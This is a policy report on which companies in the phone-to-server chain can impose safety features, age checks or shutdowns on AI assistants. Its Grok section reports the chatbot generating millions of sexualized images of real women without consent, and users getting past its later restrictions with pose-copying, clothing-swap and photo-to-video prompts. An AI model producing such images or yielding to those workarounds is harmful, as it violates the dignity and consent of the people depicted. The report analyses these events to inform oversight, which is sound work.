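# Who Can Enforce Safety Features, Age Checks and Shutdowns on AI Assistants: Operating System Vendors, Device Makers and Model Providers

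## The companies between a person and an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Siri or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Each assistant depends on a model, which is software that a company has trained on text and other data to produce replies. On a phone, a question usually passes through several companies' products, even though the assistant looks like the product of one. More than one of those companies can change, restrict or stop what the assistant does.

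People who want to intervene generally want a safety feature, an age check or a shutdown. A safety feature changes what the assistant does. For example, the assistant may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or may show a helpline number when a user writes about suicide. An age check changes what users get according to their age. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026) splits the check into three steps: someone assesses the user's age, someone passes the result to the app, and someone applies the resulting protection or restriction, without which the check protects nobody. A shutdown stops the assistant for one user, for one app or for everyone who relies on a given model. These categories sometimes overlap. A company that bars under-18s from its chatbot, for example, uses an age check to shut the chatbot down for part of its audience.

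### Who does what

A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and either runs it on its own servers or releases it for others to run. The app developer builds the product that a person types or talks into, and may be the model provider or one of its customers. An app store, such as Google Play or Apple's App Store, distributes the app. The operating system vendor controls the software that runs the device (Apple for iOS, Google for Android), and the device maker builds and sells the hardware. The hardware, operating system and app store make up the device layer, which is everything between the person and the assistant's own software.

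Three different companies can supply the three parts of the device layer. Winecoff and Cooper, of a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, make this point in criticizing several American state bills that would put identical duties on all three. In practice, a few large firms each hold most of the roles, and Google holds all of them: it trains Gemini, builds the Gemini app, runs Google Play, develops Android and sells Pixel phones. OpenAI trains its models and builds ChatGPT, but it reaches most phones through operating systems and app stores that Apple and Google run.

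Apple makes the iPhone, writes iOS, runs the App Store and builds Siri, but it relies on a competitor, Google, for the underlying model. In January, the two companies jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models, which help power Siri, would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple's AI features continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling requests that need more computing power than the phone has. Because Apple operates the assistant, someone who wants Siri to behave differently has to go to Apple.

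Samsung's position is more complicated. Its Galaxy phones run Android, which Google writes and Samsung modifies under the name One UI. The Galaxy S26 offers three assistants, according to Android Authority's *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has* (2026): Samsung's Bixby, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity, from the AI search company of the same name. Samsung has built Perplexity's API (application programming interface) into the phone's system software, so that Samsung's software can call on Perplexity's. Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* describes an agent that responds to "Hey Plex" and works inside the phone's notes, clock, gallery, reminder and calendar apps. But Samsung's (2026) instructions to owners begin with downloading the Perplexity app, logging in and choosing it as the default assistant. A downloaded app can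 thus take over the side button from a system assistant, which is built into the operating system and has access that ordinary apps lack.

### One question, from screen to server and back

Suppose someone opens the ChatGPT app on a Galaxy phone and types: how much paracetamol can I take in a day?

The keyboard is a separate app, made by Samsung, Google or another developer, and it handles every letter of the question before ChatGPT does. Its developer could log the words, and autocorrect already changes them. The operating system then passes the text to ChatGPT and draws the screen. Google and Samsung both write code at this level. Such code could in principle capture the screen, hold back the text or refuse to start ChatGPT, although neither company needs to read anyone's chats to run a phone.

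Samsung controls the phone, but in everyday use it has limited control over another company's app. *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports a test of a One UI beta whose automation tool can send a prompt to an assistant. Perplexity accepted the prompt and read its answer aloud without further input. In Gemini, the prompt appeared in the text box, but the user had to tap to send it because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to send automatically.

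The question next reaches OpenAI's app, which can log it, attach other material to it or decline to send it. Google Play delivers the app and its updates, so Google can stop new downloads there, but questions don't pass through the store.

The app encrypts the question before it leaves the phone. The mobile carrier or the owner of the Wi-Fi network can normally see that the phone is exchanging data with OpenAI's servers, and roughly how much, but can't read or change the question. Either can block the connection on its own network, as a school might, but a pupil can get around the school's block by switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data.

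Several companies that few users think about operate between the network and the model. OpenAI (2026) lists the firms that process data for its API and for the business and education versions of ChatGPT. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, handles traffic at the data centre nearest the user. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras supply cloud infrastructure, which makes Google both a rival and a supplier to OpenAI. For consumer accounts, OpenAI discloses only categories of supplier, including cloud and content delivery services. These firms work on OpenAI's instructions. An infrastructure company could cut OpenAI off as a customer, and some could technically inspect the data they carry, but none of them is in the business of deciding how a chatbot should answer questions.

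OpenAI is. On its servers the question becomes readable text attached to an account, and the company can add instructions for the model, send the question to a different model, refuse it, or check the answer before releasing it. It also keeps records. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version of May, the company collects:

- the prompt itself and any files that come with it
- the IP address, from which it works out a general location
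- the date and time of the request
- the device's name, identifiers and operating system.

According to ConductAtlas's summary, a revision that took effect in September covers similar kinds of data. Under the May policy, OpenAI also monitors content for misuse and estimates users' ages to give them an age-appropriate experience. If the person asking about paracetamol is a teenager whose parent has linked the account, OpenAI may alert the parent when it detects a serious safety concern. If the account belongs to an employer, the employer's administrators may be able to read the chat. On the API and ChatGPT Business, OpenAI may send samples of content flagged by its models to outside moderators at contractors such as TaskUs and Accenture.

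The chat then stays on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes it, after which OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security, safety and legal duties. For example, Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that a court in a case involving the New York Times required OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, an obligation that ended in September 2025. Courts can reach whatever the companies in the chain have stored, even though courts are not part of the chain.

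The answer travels back along the same route, encrypted until the app displays it. The operating system draws it on the screen and may show part of it in a notification. The device layer then has access to the text again, but to little of the context that would help in judging it, such as the earlier conversation on OpenAI's servers, the age estimate and the record of previous warnings.

Winecoff and Cooper base their argument about responsibility on this difference. App developers control how a product functions, so only they can redesign it. On this account, operating systems and app stores have limited visibility into what an app does and can only block or allow the whole app. A family that wants to keep a chatbot for schoolwork but switch off another feature needs the developer's help. The claim is slightly too strong, since a phone's settings can also limit the hours an app is available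 or silence its notifications. But it holds for any control that depends on the content of a conversation, as most safety features for assistants do.

### The forms an assistant takes

The paracetamol question went through a downloaded app whose developer also trained the model. Other arrangements move the control elsewhere.

The same person could have typed the question into ChatGPT's website. The browser then replaces the app and no app store is involved, so the website would still work on the same phone if every store removed the ChatGPT app. With a system assistant such as Siri, one company controls the assistant, the operating system and the hardware, and can change any of them without another firm's permission.

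Many apps use a model that another company runs. A tutoring company may build its own app and send each pupil's question to OpenAI through the API. The tutoring company knows the pupil, but OpenAI may not know who wrote the text it receives. OpenAI's agreement with the tutoring company, not its consumer privacy policy, governs that data. OpenAI can refuse particular requests or cut off the whole app, while the tutoring company makes the finer decisions about each pupil. OpenAI has begun to make this division less clear. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news site's record of OpenAI's September developer conference, lists a "sign in with ChatGPT" option that lets people use their own ChatGPT plan inside the products of 16 partners, where OpenAI presumably knows which account each request comes from.

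A local app running an open-weight model doesn't use a server. The model's developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Once the files are on a computer, questions can be answered there, leaving nothing for the model provider or a network operator to intercept. The operating system vendor can still try to block the app, but this works far better on phones than on desktop computers. Winecoff and Cooper note that people install desktop software from many sources and can sometimes modify the operating system itself.

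On dedicated gadgets and toys, by contrast, the device maker usually chooses the model, writes the software and runs the service that connects them. These devices often have no app store, and some have no screen. The maker of a talking doll is in effect a third-party app developer that also makes the device, and it carries most of the responsibility that several firms share on a phone.

| Form | Example | Company best placed to act | What limits that company |
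|---|---|---|---|
| System assistant | Siri on an iPhone | Operating system vendor | The user can turn to a downloaded assistant or a website |
| Downloaded app | ChatGPT app on a Galaxy phone | App developer | It may not know the user's real age |
| Website | ChatGPT in a browser | App developer, as operator of the site | It has less information from the device than an app would |
| Third-party app that rents a model | Tutoring app built on OpenAI's API | App developer, with the model provider as backstop | The model provider may not know who the user is |
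| Local app running an open-weight model | Desktop program with a downloaded model | Operating system vendor, by blocking the program | The user can alter the model or change operating system |
| Dedicated gadget or toy | Talking doll connected to a rented model | Device maker | A small maker may fold and leave the product unsupported |

"Best placed" here means able to act most precisely on the assistant in question, regardless of who should act or who is legally required to.

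### How many people each company reaches

Two companies write the operating systems on nearly all the world's phones. Android accounted for 68.5% of mobile web traffic between January and September 2026 and iOS for 31.3%, according to StatCounter analytics data compiled by MobiLoud (2026). The split is different for sales of new smartphones, according to worldwide second-quarter figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, reported by NoypiGeeks.

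| Market, second quarter of 2026 | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73% | 20% | 5% |
| United States | 49% | 51% | – |
| China | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| India | 91% | 9% | – |

For a measure that has to reach assistants already in use, web traffic is a better guide than sales because it reflects the phones people are using, not just the ones they have recently bought. Sales shares also vary with the season, as with the iPhone's 69% of American sales in the last quarter of 2025. The one large exception is HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system for its own phones, which barely appears in StatCounter's traffic data but runs on about a quarter of the new phones sold in China. A rule that bound only Apple and Google would not cover those phones.

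The largest assistants now have audiences on the scale of the operating systems. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. The number of separate people may be lower, since OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). A monthly count is higher than a weekly count of the same audience, so the gap between the two assistants is wider than it looks.

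Neither figure includes everyone who uses these companies' models through somebody else's app. API traffic, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), gives a rough idea of the size of that business. OpenAI put its API traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute earlier in 2026, and Google's had reached nearly 32 billion by October, after growing 40% in three months. Much of this traffic is software work that involves no member of the public. The rest reaches people who may never have opened ChatGPT or Gemini and may not know which company's model is answering them.

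## What each company can technically enforce

Operating system vendors have the most enforcement tools. Apple, for example, can prevent an app from opening on any iPhone, but it can't see what ChatGPT told someone about paracetamol. OpenAI, which can see and change that answer, can't stop that person from opening another chatbot.

### Apple's controls on the iPhone

A company that wants to put a chatbot on iPhones has to join Apple's developer programme. Apple verifies the identity of the person or business before issuing a certificate, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. The company then uses the certificate to sign its app, which creates a cryptographic signature that no longer matches the code if anyone changes it. The core of the operating system checks this signature and runs only code that traces back to a certificate from Apple.

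In most countries the app must also come through the App Store, where every app has to pass automated and human review, as Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains. A reviewer can test a chatbot with a few questions, but the answers come from a model on a server, and the developer can replace that model after approval without sending Apple anything. The signature has the same limit because it covers only the code on the phone.

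Once installed, the app runs in a sandbox, which separates it from other apps' data. It needs the user's permission to use the microphone, camera, location or contacts, and the user can withdraw each permission later. Apple can change these rules for every app through a system update. Apple's January security guide also lists Background Security Improvements, a separate channel for small fixes between full releases (Apple, 2026).

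As a last resort, Apple can revoke the permission that lets installed software run. It has especially direct control over apps that businesses write for their own staff, because the first time someone opens one, the phone must confirm with Apple that the app may run.

In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open their systems to competitors, has required Apple to allow rival app stores and downloads from developers' websites. Apple still checks those apps in a process it calls notarization. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes automated checks and human review for malware, fraud, hidden data collection and serious bugs. SC Media reports that Apple then signs the app itself and repeats the process for every update. If Apple later finds known malware in an installed app, iOS stops the app from launching.

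Apps in the App Store must also meet Apple's content and commerce rules, but apps distributed elsewhere don't have to. Notarization bars apps that promote physical harm, but if a chatbot broke only Apple's rules on sexual content, for example, Apple could remove it from the App Store and it could still reach European iPhones through a rival store.

Apple has withdrawn notarization for reasons other than malware. In August 2025, the file-sharing app iTorrent disappeared from AltStore PAL, a rival to Apple's App Store. Its developer didn't know why, according to TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client*. Apple then said it had acted to comply with sanctions rules. 9to5Mac's *Torrent app unavailable at AltStore PAL following apparent notarization revocation by Apple* reports that withdrawal blocks both distribution and use of an app, wherever the user got it.

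### Macs, Windows and Linux

Apple is less strict on Macs. Owners can download software from the internet, but by default it must be notarized before it will launch, according to Apple's *App security overview*. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* ties this requirement to the default settings of Gatekeeper, the Mac's built-in check on downloaded programs. Apple can also revoke an app's notarization. A post on its developer forum, *Programmatically Detected if a Notarization Ticket has been Revoked*, shows Gatekeeper blocking an app whose developer signature was still valid. But Mac owners can override Gatekeeper, while iPhone owners can't override code signing.

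Windows is even less restrictive. In February, Windows Latest's *Windows to allow only signed apps and drivers to run by default* (2026) reported that Windows still let a wide range of unsigned software run. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) describes a plan for Windows to run only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, while letting users and administrators override the rule. Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* reports that Microsoft also plans phone-style permission prompts for files, cameras and microphones, and expects AI agents to meet higher standards of transparency.

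On Linux, the owner can modify everything, including the operating system. The group that maintains a version of Linux can drop a program from its collection, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Winecoff and Cooper conclude that making desktop computers as hard to circumvent as phones would probably require significantly restricting what people can run, and may be infeasible for many machines already in use.

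| System | What runs by default | How the owner can run something else | How the vendor can stop an installed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | Apps that Apple has reviewed, or notarized in the EU | Only by breaking the phone's protections ("jailbreaking") | Withdraw the certificate or notarization |
| Android | Apps from any source, with developer registration becoming a condition | A one-day procedure, or a computer connected to the phone | Google's malware scanner, which the owner can turn off |
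| macOS | Signed and notarized apps | Override Gatekeeper | Revoke notarization |
| Windows | Most software, some of it after a warning | Usually by clicking through the warning | Microsoft's antivirus, which the owner can replace |
| Linux | Whatever the owner installs | No barrier to overcome | No general power to do so |

### Google's developer verification

Android has always allowed sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the official store. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced a Google policy that requires developers to verify their identity with the company and register their apps before people can install them in the ordinary way. The rule applies to certified devices, which are those that Google has approved to carry its apps and services. According to TechSpot, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

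Frey compares the policy to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app, so a verified developer could distribute a chatbot with no safeguards.

The rule took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In January 2027 Google will begin extending the checks to all countries, starting with Google Play and the stores of six phone makers. Over the following months it will add every other source, including direct downloads and open-source collections (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

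Owners can still install unregistered apps. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists what they have to do:

1. Open the phone's developer options and allow apps from unverified developers.
2. Enter a PIN or use a fingerprint, and confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
3. Restart the phone.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

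Google designed these steps to protect people whom a scammer is coaching over the phone. Google's post *Android developer verification* explains that the restart cuts off the call or any remote access, and that the wait gives the victim time to think. An owner goes through the steps only once. People with technical skills can avoid them by installing apps from a computer with ADB, a developer tool.

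Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. Most installs come from Google Play, so the figure overstates coverage elsewhere. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), a June post, reported that registered apps made up nearly all installs on Play and "a large majority" of those from other sources. If Google removed a chatbot from Play, its new installs would have to come from those other sources.

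### The dispute over sideloading

Google defends the rule as a way to fight fraud, arguing that anonymity lets the same criminals return under a new name each time it removes one of their apps. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, up from "over 50 times" in Frey's announcement seven months earlier. Brazil's federation of banks has praised the plan, as have government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand.

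The malware figures are hard to interpret because neither post explains how Google counted, and Google is comparing its own store with everyone else's. The figures also don't show that identity checks would solve the problem. Apple already ties Mac software to verified developers, yet ITPro's *Common malware slipped past the macOS notarization process twice* describes malware that Apple revoked and that returned two days later under a different developer ID. Registration makes it harder to return, which may deter some criminals, but people can evidently obtain a second identity.

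Opponents mainly object to the power that registration gives Google. In February, 54 organizations, including the Tor Project and the email company Proton, signed Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026). The letter argues that Android's sandbox, warnings and malware scanner are enough, and that central registration would let Google disable any app across Android for any reason. EFF, an American digital-rights group that also signed, adds that governments will use any control a company builds over which apps people can install. Its example is ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, which Apple removed at least partly in response to government threats.

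F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source Android apps, objects on practical grounds because it can't register apps on behalf of their developers or force them to register with Google. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the store expects the rule to end the project in its present form.

Google has made concessions since the letter. In August it launched the procedure for unregistered apps and a free account that lets students and hobbyists share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government identification. These changes help small projects and determined users, but they do much less for someone who writes a privacy tool for thousands of people and has good reason to stay anonymous, because each user would have to go through the waiting period or use a computer to install it.

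Free-software groups make a similar complaint about Apple. *Legal Corner* (2025), from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), supports a complaint to the European Commission by two civil-liberties organizations, ARTICLE 19 and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. They contend that notarization breaches the DMA because it keeps Apple in charge of apps that never enter its store. They also objected to Apple's conditions for opening a rival store, which included a €1 million letter of credit or a million installs a year. Apple relaxed those conditions in October 2026 and now accepts, for example, a completed financial audit, but it still requires notarization. FSFE would prefer several independent curators, who would rebuild each app from its published code to confirm that the two match. Apple says that even with its safeguards, distribution outside the App Store exposes people to more malware,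 fraud and harmful content.

Developer verification has a modest security benefit for AI assistants because Google doesn't look at what the chatbot does. Its main value is that it would identify a developer whom a regulator or court could pursue. The concern about power applies in full, because Apple or Google would block a dangerous assistant using the same kind of control over apps that Apple used to remove ICEBlock.

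### Pre-installed apps, firmware and late updates

A phone maker such as Samsung or Xiaomi decides which assistants come with the phone and which one a button opens. It often lets the owner disable a pre-installed assistant without deleting it. The maker also writes or supplies the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and checks the operating system's signature when the phone is switched on. Owners can't replace Android with their own version unless the maker lets them turn off this check.

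Android device makers are weakest at delivering updates. Google publishes a new version of Android, the maker adapts it to each model, and a mobile carrier may then test the result. Cheap phones can get a new version months late or never. A safety feature that depends on the latest Android will therefore not reach many phones in use, while Apple can send an update directly to every iPhone it still supports.

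Google avoids this delay for some parts of Android by delivering them through its own update channels, without waiting for the maker. Developer verification works this way, and Simons notes that it covers phones running Android 7, released in 2016. The service that checks registration arrives automatically on most Android devices. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* calls the service a virus, estimates that it has reached as many as 4 billion devices, and complains that owners can't disable it. "Virus" is polemic, but the estimate gives an idea of how many devices Google can reach without the phone makers' help.

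### Proving what a phone is running

A server ordinarily can't detect whether a question came from the genuine ChatGPT app or from a copy with the age check removed. Attestation is a way to prove that a device runs unmodified software. In a typical design, a chip in the device holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server sends a random number, and the device returns that number with a statement about its software, signed with the key. The server checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted company. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply.

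Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity are services of this kind for app developers. Microsoft is bringing something similar to ordinary PCs. Its *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) introduces a feature that combines several protections into one result. According to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Baseline Protection Preview* (2026), the PC passes or fails on seven checks, and each app decides what to do about a failure. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that testers already have the feature and that Microsoft plans a wider release in 2027.

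Attestation would let OpenAI refuse requests from tampered apps, or trust an age signal only when it comes from an unmodified phone. It can't show who is holding the phone. Ordinary websites can't rely on attestation, so a person whose altered app stops working can usually use the website instead. Attestation can also shut out people who have replaced their phone's software for harmless reasons, such as keeping an old handset secure after its maker stops sending updates.

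### The model provider's controls

Model providers set out what people may not do with a model in a usage policy, which is a contract, and can enforce it at several points on their servers. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognize one kind of content, can score a question before the main model receives it. The provider can give the main model hidden instructions for handling a subject, and the model's training also leads it to decline some requests. Another classifier can check the answer as the model produces it and cut it short. Because these controls work on the text itself, a provider can block instructions for making a nerve agent and still help with chemistry homework.

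When a harm is rare, most of a filter's alarms are false. If 100 of a million conversations involve real danger, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. False alarms do little harm if the provider only shows a helpline number, but if it closes the account each time, it will shut out about a hundred innocent people for every dangerous conversation it catches.

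An account ban makes sense after repeated or serious misuse, when the provider has more evidence than a single flag. However, the banned person can often open a new account with another email address. Requiring a phone number or an identity document makes this harder, but the provider then collects more data from everyone else.

If another company's app uses the model through an API, the provider can also cancel that customer's access. The app's next request then fails, and the assistant stops for all its users, including those who did nothing wrong. OpenAI can single out one abuser instead, but only if the customer attaches a scrambled identifier for each user. A customer that loses access can switch to a rival's model, sometimes with only small changes to its code, so the app may stop only briefly.

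None of these tools works on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The provider can publish a safer version and enforce its licence in court, but it can't alter or switch off the copies that people already have.

### Can the device layer do more than block an app?

Permissions are the clearest exception to Winecoff and Cooper's claim that operating systems and app stores can only block or allow whole apps. If a parent refuses a chatbot access to the microphone, the child can't talk to it aloud but can still type. Winecoff and Cooper say that night-time notifications and feeds built to hold attention harm young people. A phone can silence the notifications by itself, but it can't redesign the feeds.

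A system-wide web filter can block a chatbot's site without blocking the rest of the web, but it generally can't distinguish one conversation on that site from another. Software on the phone can also recognize nudity in an image without sending the image to a server, though developers at other companies usually have to build this feature into their apps. Judging text is harder, because the same sentence can be harmless in a novel and alarming in a message from a distressed teenager.

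Stores can also change a single feature indirectly by requiring developers to change it if they want to stay in the store. Apple's EU terms, for example, require developers whose apps take payments outside Apple's system to put those purchases behind a parental gate for users under 13. Threatening to remove an app can therefore target one feature, while removal takes away the whole app. The threat works only if developers believe it, which is why the dispute over the chatbot Grok was important.

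To change how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, though, Apple or Google would still have to persuade or compel the developer.

### Five tests for any layer

To help decide where to place a safety measure, the scores below rate each company on whether it can see the harmful behaviour, whether it can act on one feature without disabling the whole app, how many users it reaches, how fast it can act, and how easily people can avoid the measure. The scores are judgements for an assistant that runs on a server and that people use on a phone.

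| Company | Sees the harm | Acts on one feature | Reach | Speed | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | High: has the text on its servers | High: can filter one type of request | Medium: everyone using its model, including through other apps | High: server changes need no update | Low: people can switch to another model |
| App developer | High: has the chat and the account history | High: designs the product | Low to medium: only its own users | High on the server, slower for changes to the app | Low: people can switch to another app |
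| App store | Low: sees the app, reviews and complaints | Medium: can demand a change | High for new downloads, low for installed copies | Medium: delisting is quick, negotiation isn't | Medium on iOS, low on Android |
| Operating system vendor | Low: lacks the context of the chat | Medium: permissions, notifications and hours of use | High: two vendors cover nearly all phones | Medium: revocation is quick, new features take longer | Medium: the website still works |
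| Device maker | Low: rarely sees more than the system vendor | Medium: controls its own assistant and buttons | Medium: only its own brand | Low: updates arrive late or stop | Medium: replacing the firmware is difficult, but the website still works |

Model providers can see harmful use of their assistants, but they are also the easiest companies for users to avoid. If OpenAI bans someone for trying to plan an attack, that person can open a rival's app within minutes, and the rival won't know about the ban. Apple and Google could make switching harder, but OpenAI would first have to tell them whom it had banned and why. That would mean sharing very sensitive information about people who may have done nothing illegal.

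The scores depend on the form of the assistant. Apple can change Siri's answers as a model provider can, and it also has the reach of an operating system vendor. The maker of a talking toy scores much higher than the maker of a phone. With an open-weight model on a laptop, the model provider scores low on every test.

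## What app stores did when AI apps broke their rules

App stores do most of their enforcement before an app or update reaches users. Apple received about 7.7 million App Store submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million, or one in four, according to its transparency report. It also removed more than 80,000 apps that were already in the store. Most rejections had nothing to do with dangerous content, and Apple doesn't publish separate figures for AI apps. Across all apps, though, rejection was far more common than removal. In 2026 Apple used rejection against Grok, one of the best-known chatbots, and removal against dozens of little-known image apps.

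### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. People can use Grok through its own app, its website or X, where its account replies publicly to posts. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress women in photos. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

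The Times used one AI model to find images of women in a sample of 525,000 and another to judge which images were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of all the images, or 41%, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualized images, but it also counted images of men and children.

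The group found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted swimwear as sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the group didn't look at the prompts or original photos or establish who had consented, so nobody knows how many of the 3 million images were made without consent.

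Musk at first held users responsible, warning on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Late on 8 January, X limited image creation to paying subscribers. The next day, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. Smalley's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes* reports that neither company responded to a request for comment.

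On 14 January, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still let users make sexual images in private.

Apple's role became public only in April, when NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* dates the reply to 30 January. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it at length, and the steps were as follows:

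1. After complaints and news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and told their developers to plan better content moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update to the Grok app, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
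4. After further changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok as "substantially improved".

The Next Web writes that Grok passed on its second submission, but by Apple's own account it took at least three.

X and Grok also stayed on Google Play. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that Google didn't publish a reply to the senators either. It isn't known whether Google privately pressured xAI.

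### How much Apple's threat achieved

MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the instigator of Grok's changes. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the published parts of Apple's letter don't give the date of each step Apple took. X had already restricted image creation before the senators wrote, and xAI had plenty of reasons to act without Apple. By the end of January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, California's attorney general and the British regulator Ofcom had opened investigations, and 35 American attorneys general had written to xAI demanding answers.

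Apple probably had more influence on Grok's own app, which X's public promises had not covered. The app was still producing sexual images in late January, but when the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit research group, tested the iPhone and Android versions for an April report, both refused to undress women in uploaded photos. Apple may not have been the only cause of the change, since a Dutch court had ordered Grok in March to stop generating such images.

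Apple had required an improvement, but the version it approved still had much of the problem. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported in February that reporters tested the chatbot after X announced its restrictions and found that it still sexualized people even when told they hadn't consented.

By April there were far fewer sexualized images on X. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* describes dozens posted over the previous month, mostly of women in towels, sports bras or tight costumes. None of the women were naked and none appeared to be minors. Grok refused or ignored many requests, but some users got around its restrictions. Some uploaded a woman's photo with a drawing of a stick figure and asked Grok to put her in the same pose. Others asked it to swap the clothes of two women or to turn a photo into a video. NBC could review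 only public posts, and experts told it that private use of the app and website was much harder to study.

Apple has no control over Grok's website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit images and videos had remained on the site until journalists asked about them. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, over sexualized images on Grok in late November.

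A change that Apple demands can help people who don't own an iPhone, because the apps and the website all rely on models running on xAI's servers. But a developer can choose to satisfy only the stricter store. The Tech Transparency Project asked both the Android and iPhone versions of WonderSnap, a video app, to show a woman dancing topless. The Android version complied, while the iPhone version refused but did put her in a bikini.

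Apple's threat also didn't apply to other apps that used xAI's models. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which notified users that xAI might process their photos and then produced an image of a topless woman. Its Tokyo developer said he hadn't known Grok could make such images, and tightened the app's settings. For a time, then, the App Store offered two apps using xAI's technology, only one of which blocked requests to undress women. As the model provider, xAI could have blocked these images for all its customers, whereas Apple would have had to find each app separately.

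### The smaller "nudify" apps

Long before the Grok scandal, app stores carried what campaigners call "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Some repaint the clothed parts of a photo, while others put the person's face on someone else's naked body. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that newer face-swap software learns a representation of the face, which keeps the face recognizable as the lighting changes between video frames. The same techniques let people remove a stranger from a holiday photo or put a friend's face in a film scene. So app stores can't ban the technology without banning many ordinary photo editors, and a reviewer who tests an app only on innocent pictures will find nothing wrong.

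For *Broken Promises*, published in January, Tech Transparency Project researchers searched Google Play and the App Store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and added apps from a list compiled by the broadcaster CNBC. They tested the apps' free features on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. If an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it advertised. They found 64 apps that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini, of which 55 were on Google Play, 47 were on the App Store and 38 were in both stores. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million.

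In the April report, the group entered seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could undress women: 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. For example, typing "AI NS" into the App Store brought up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw".

| Report | Store | Apps found | Apps removed soon afterwards |
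|---|---|---|---|
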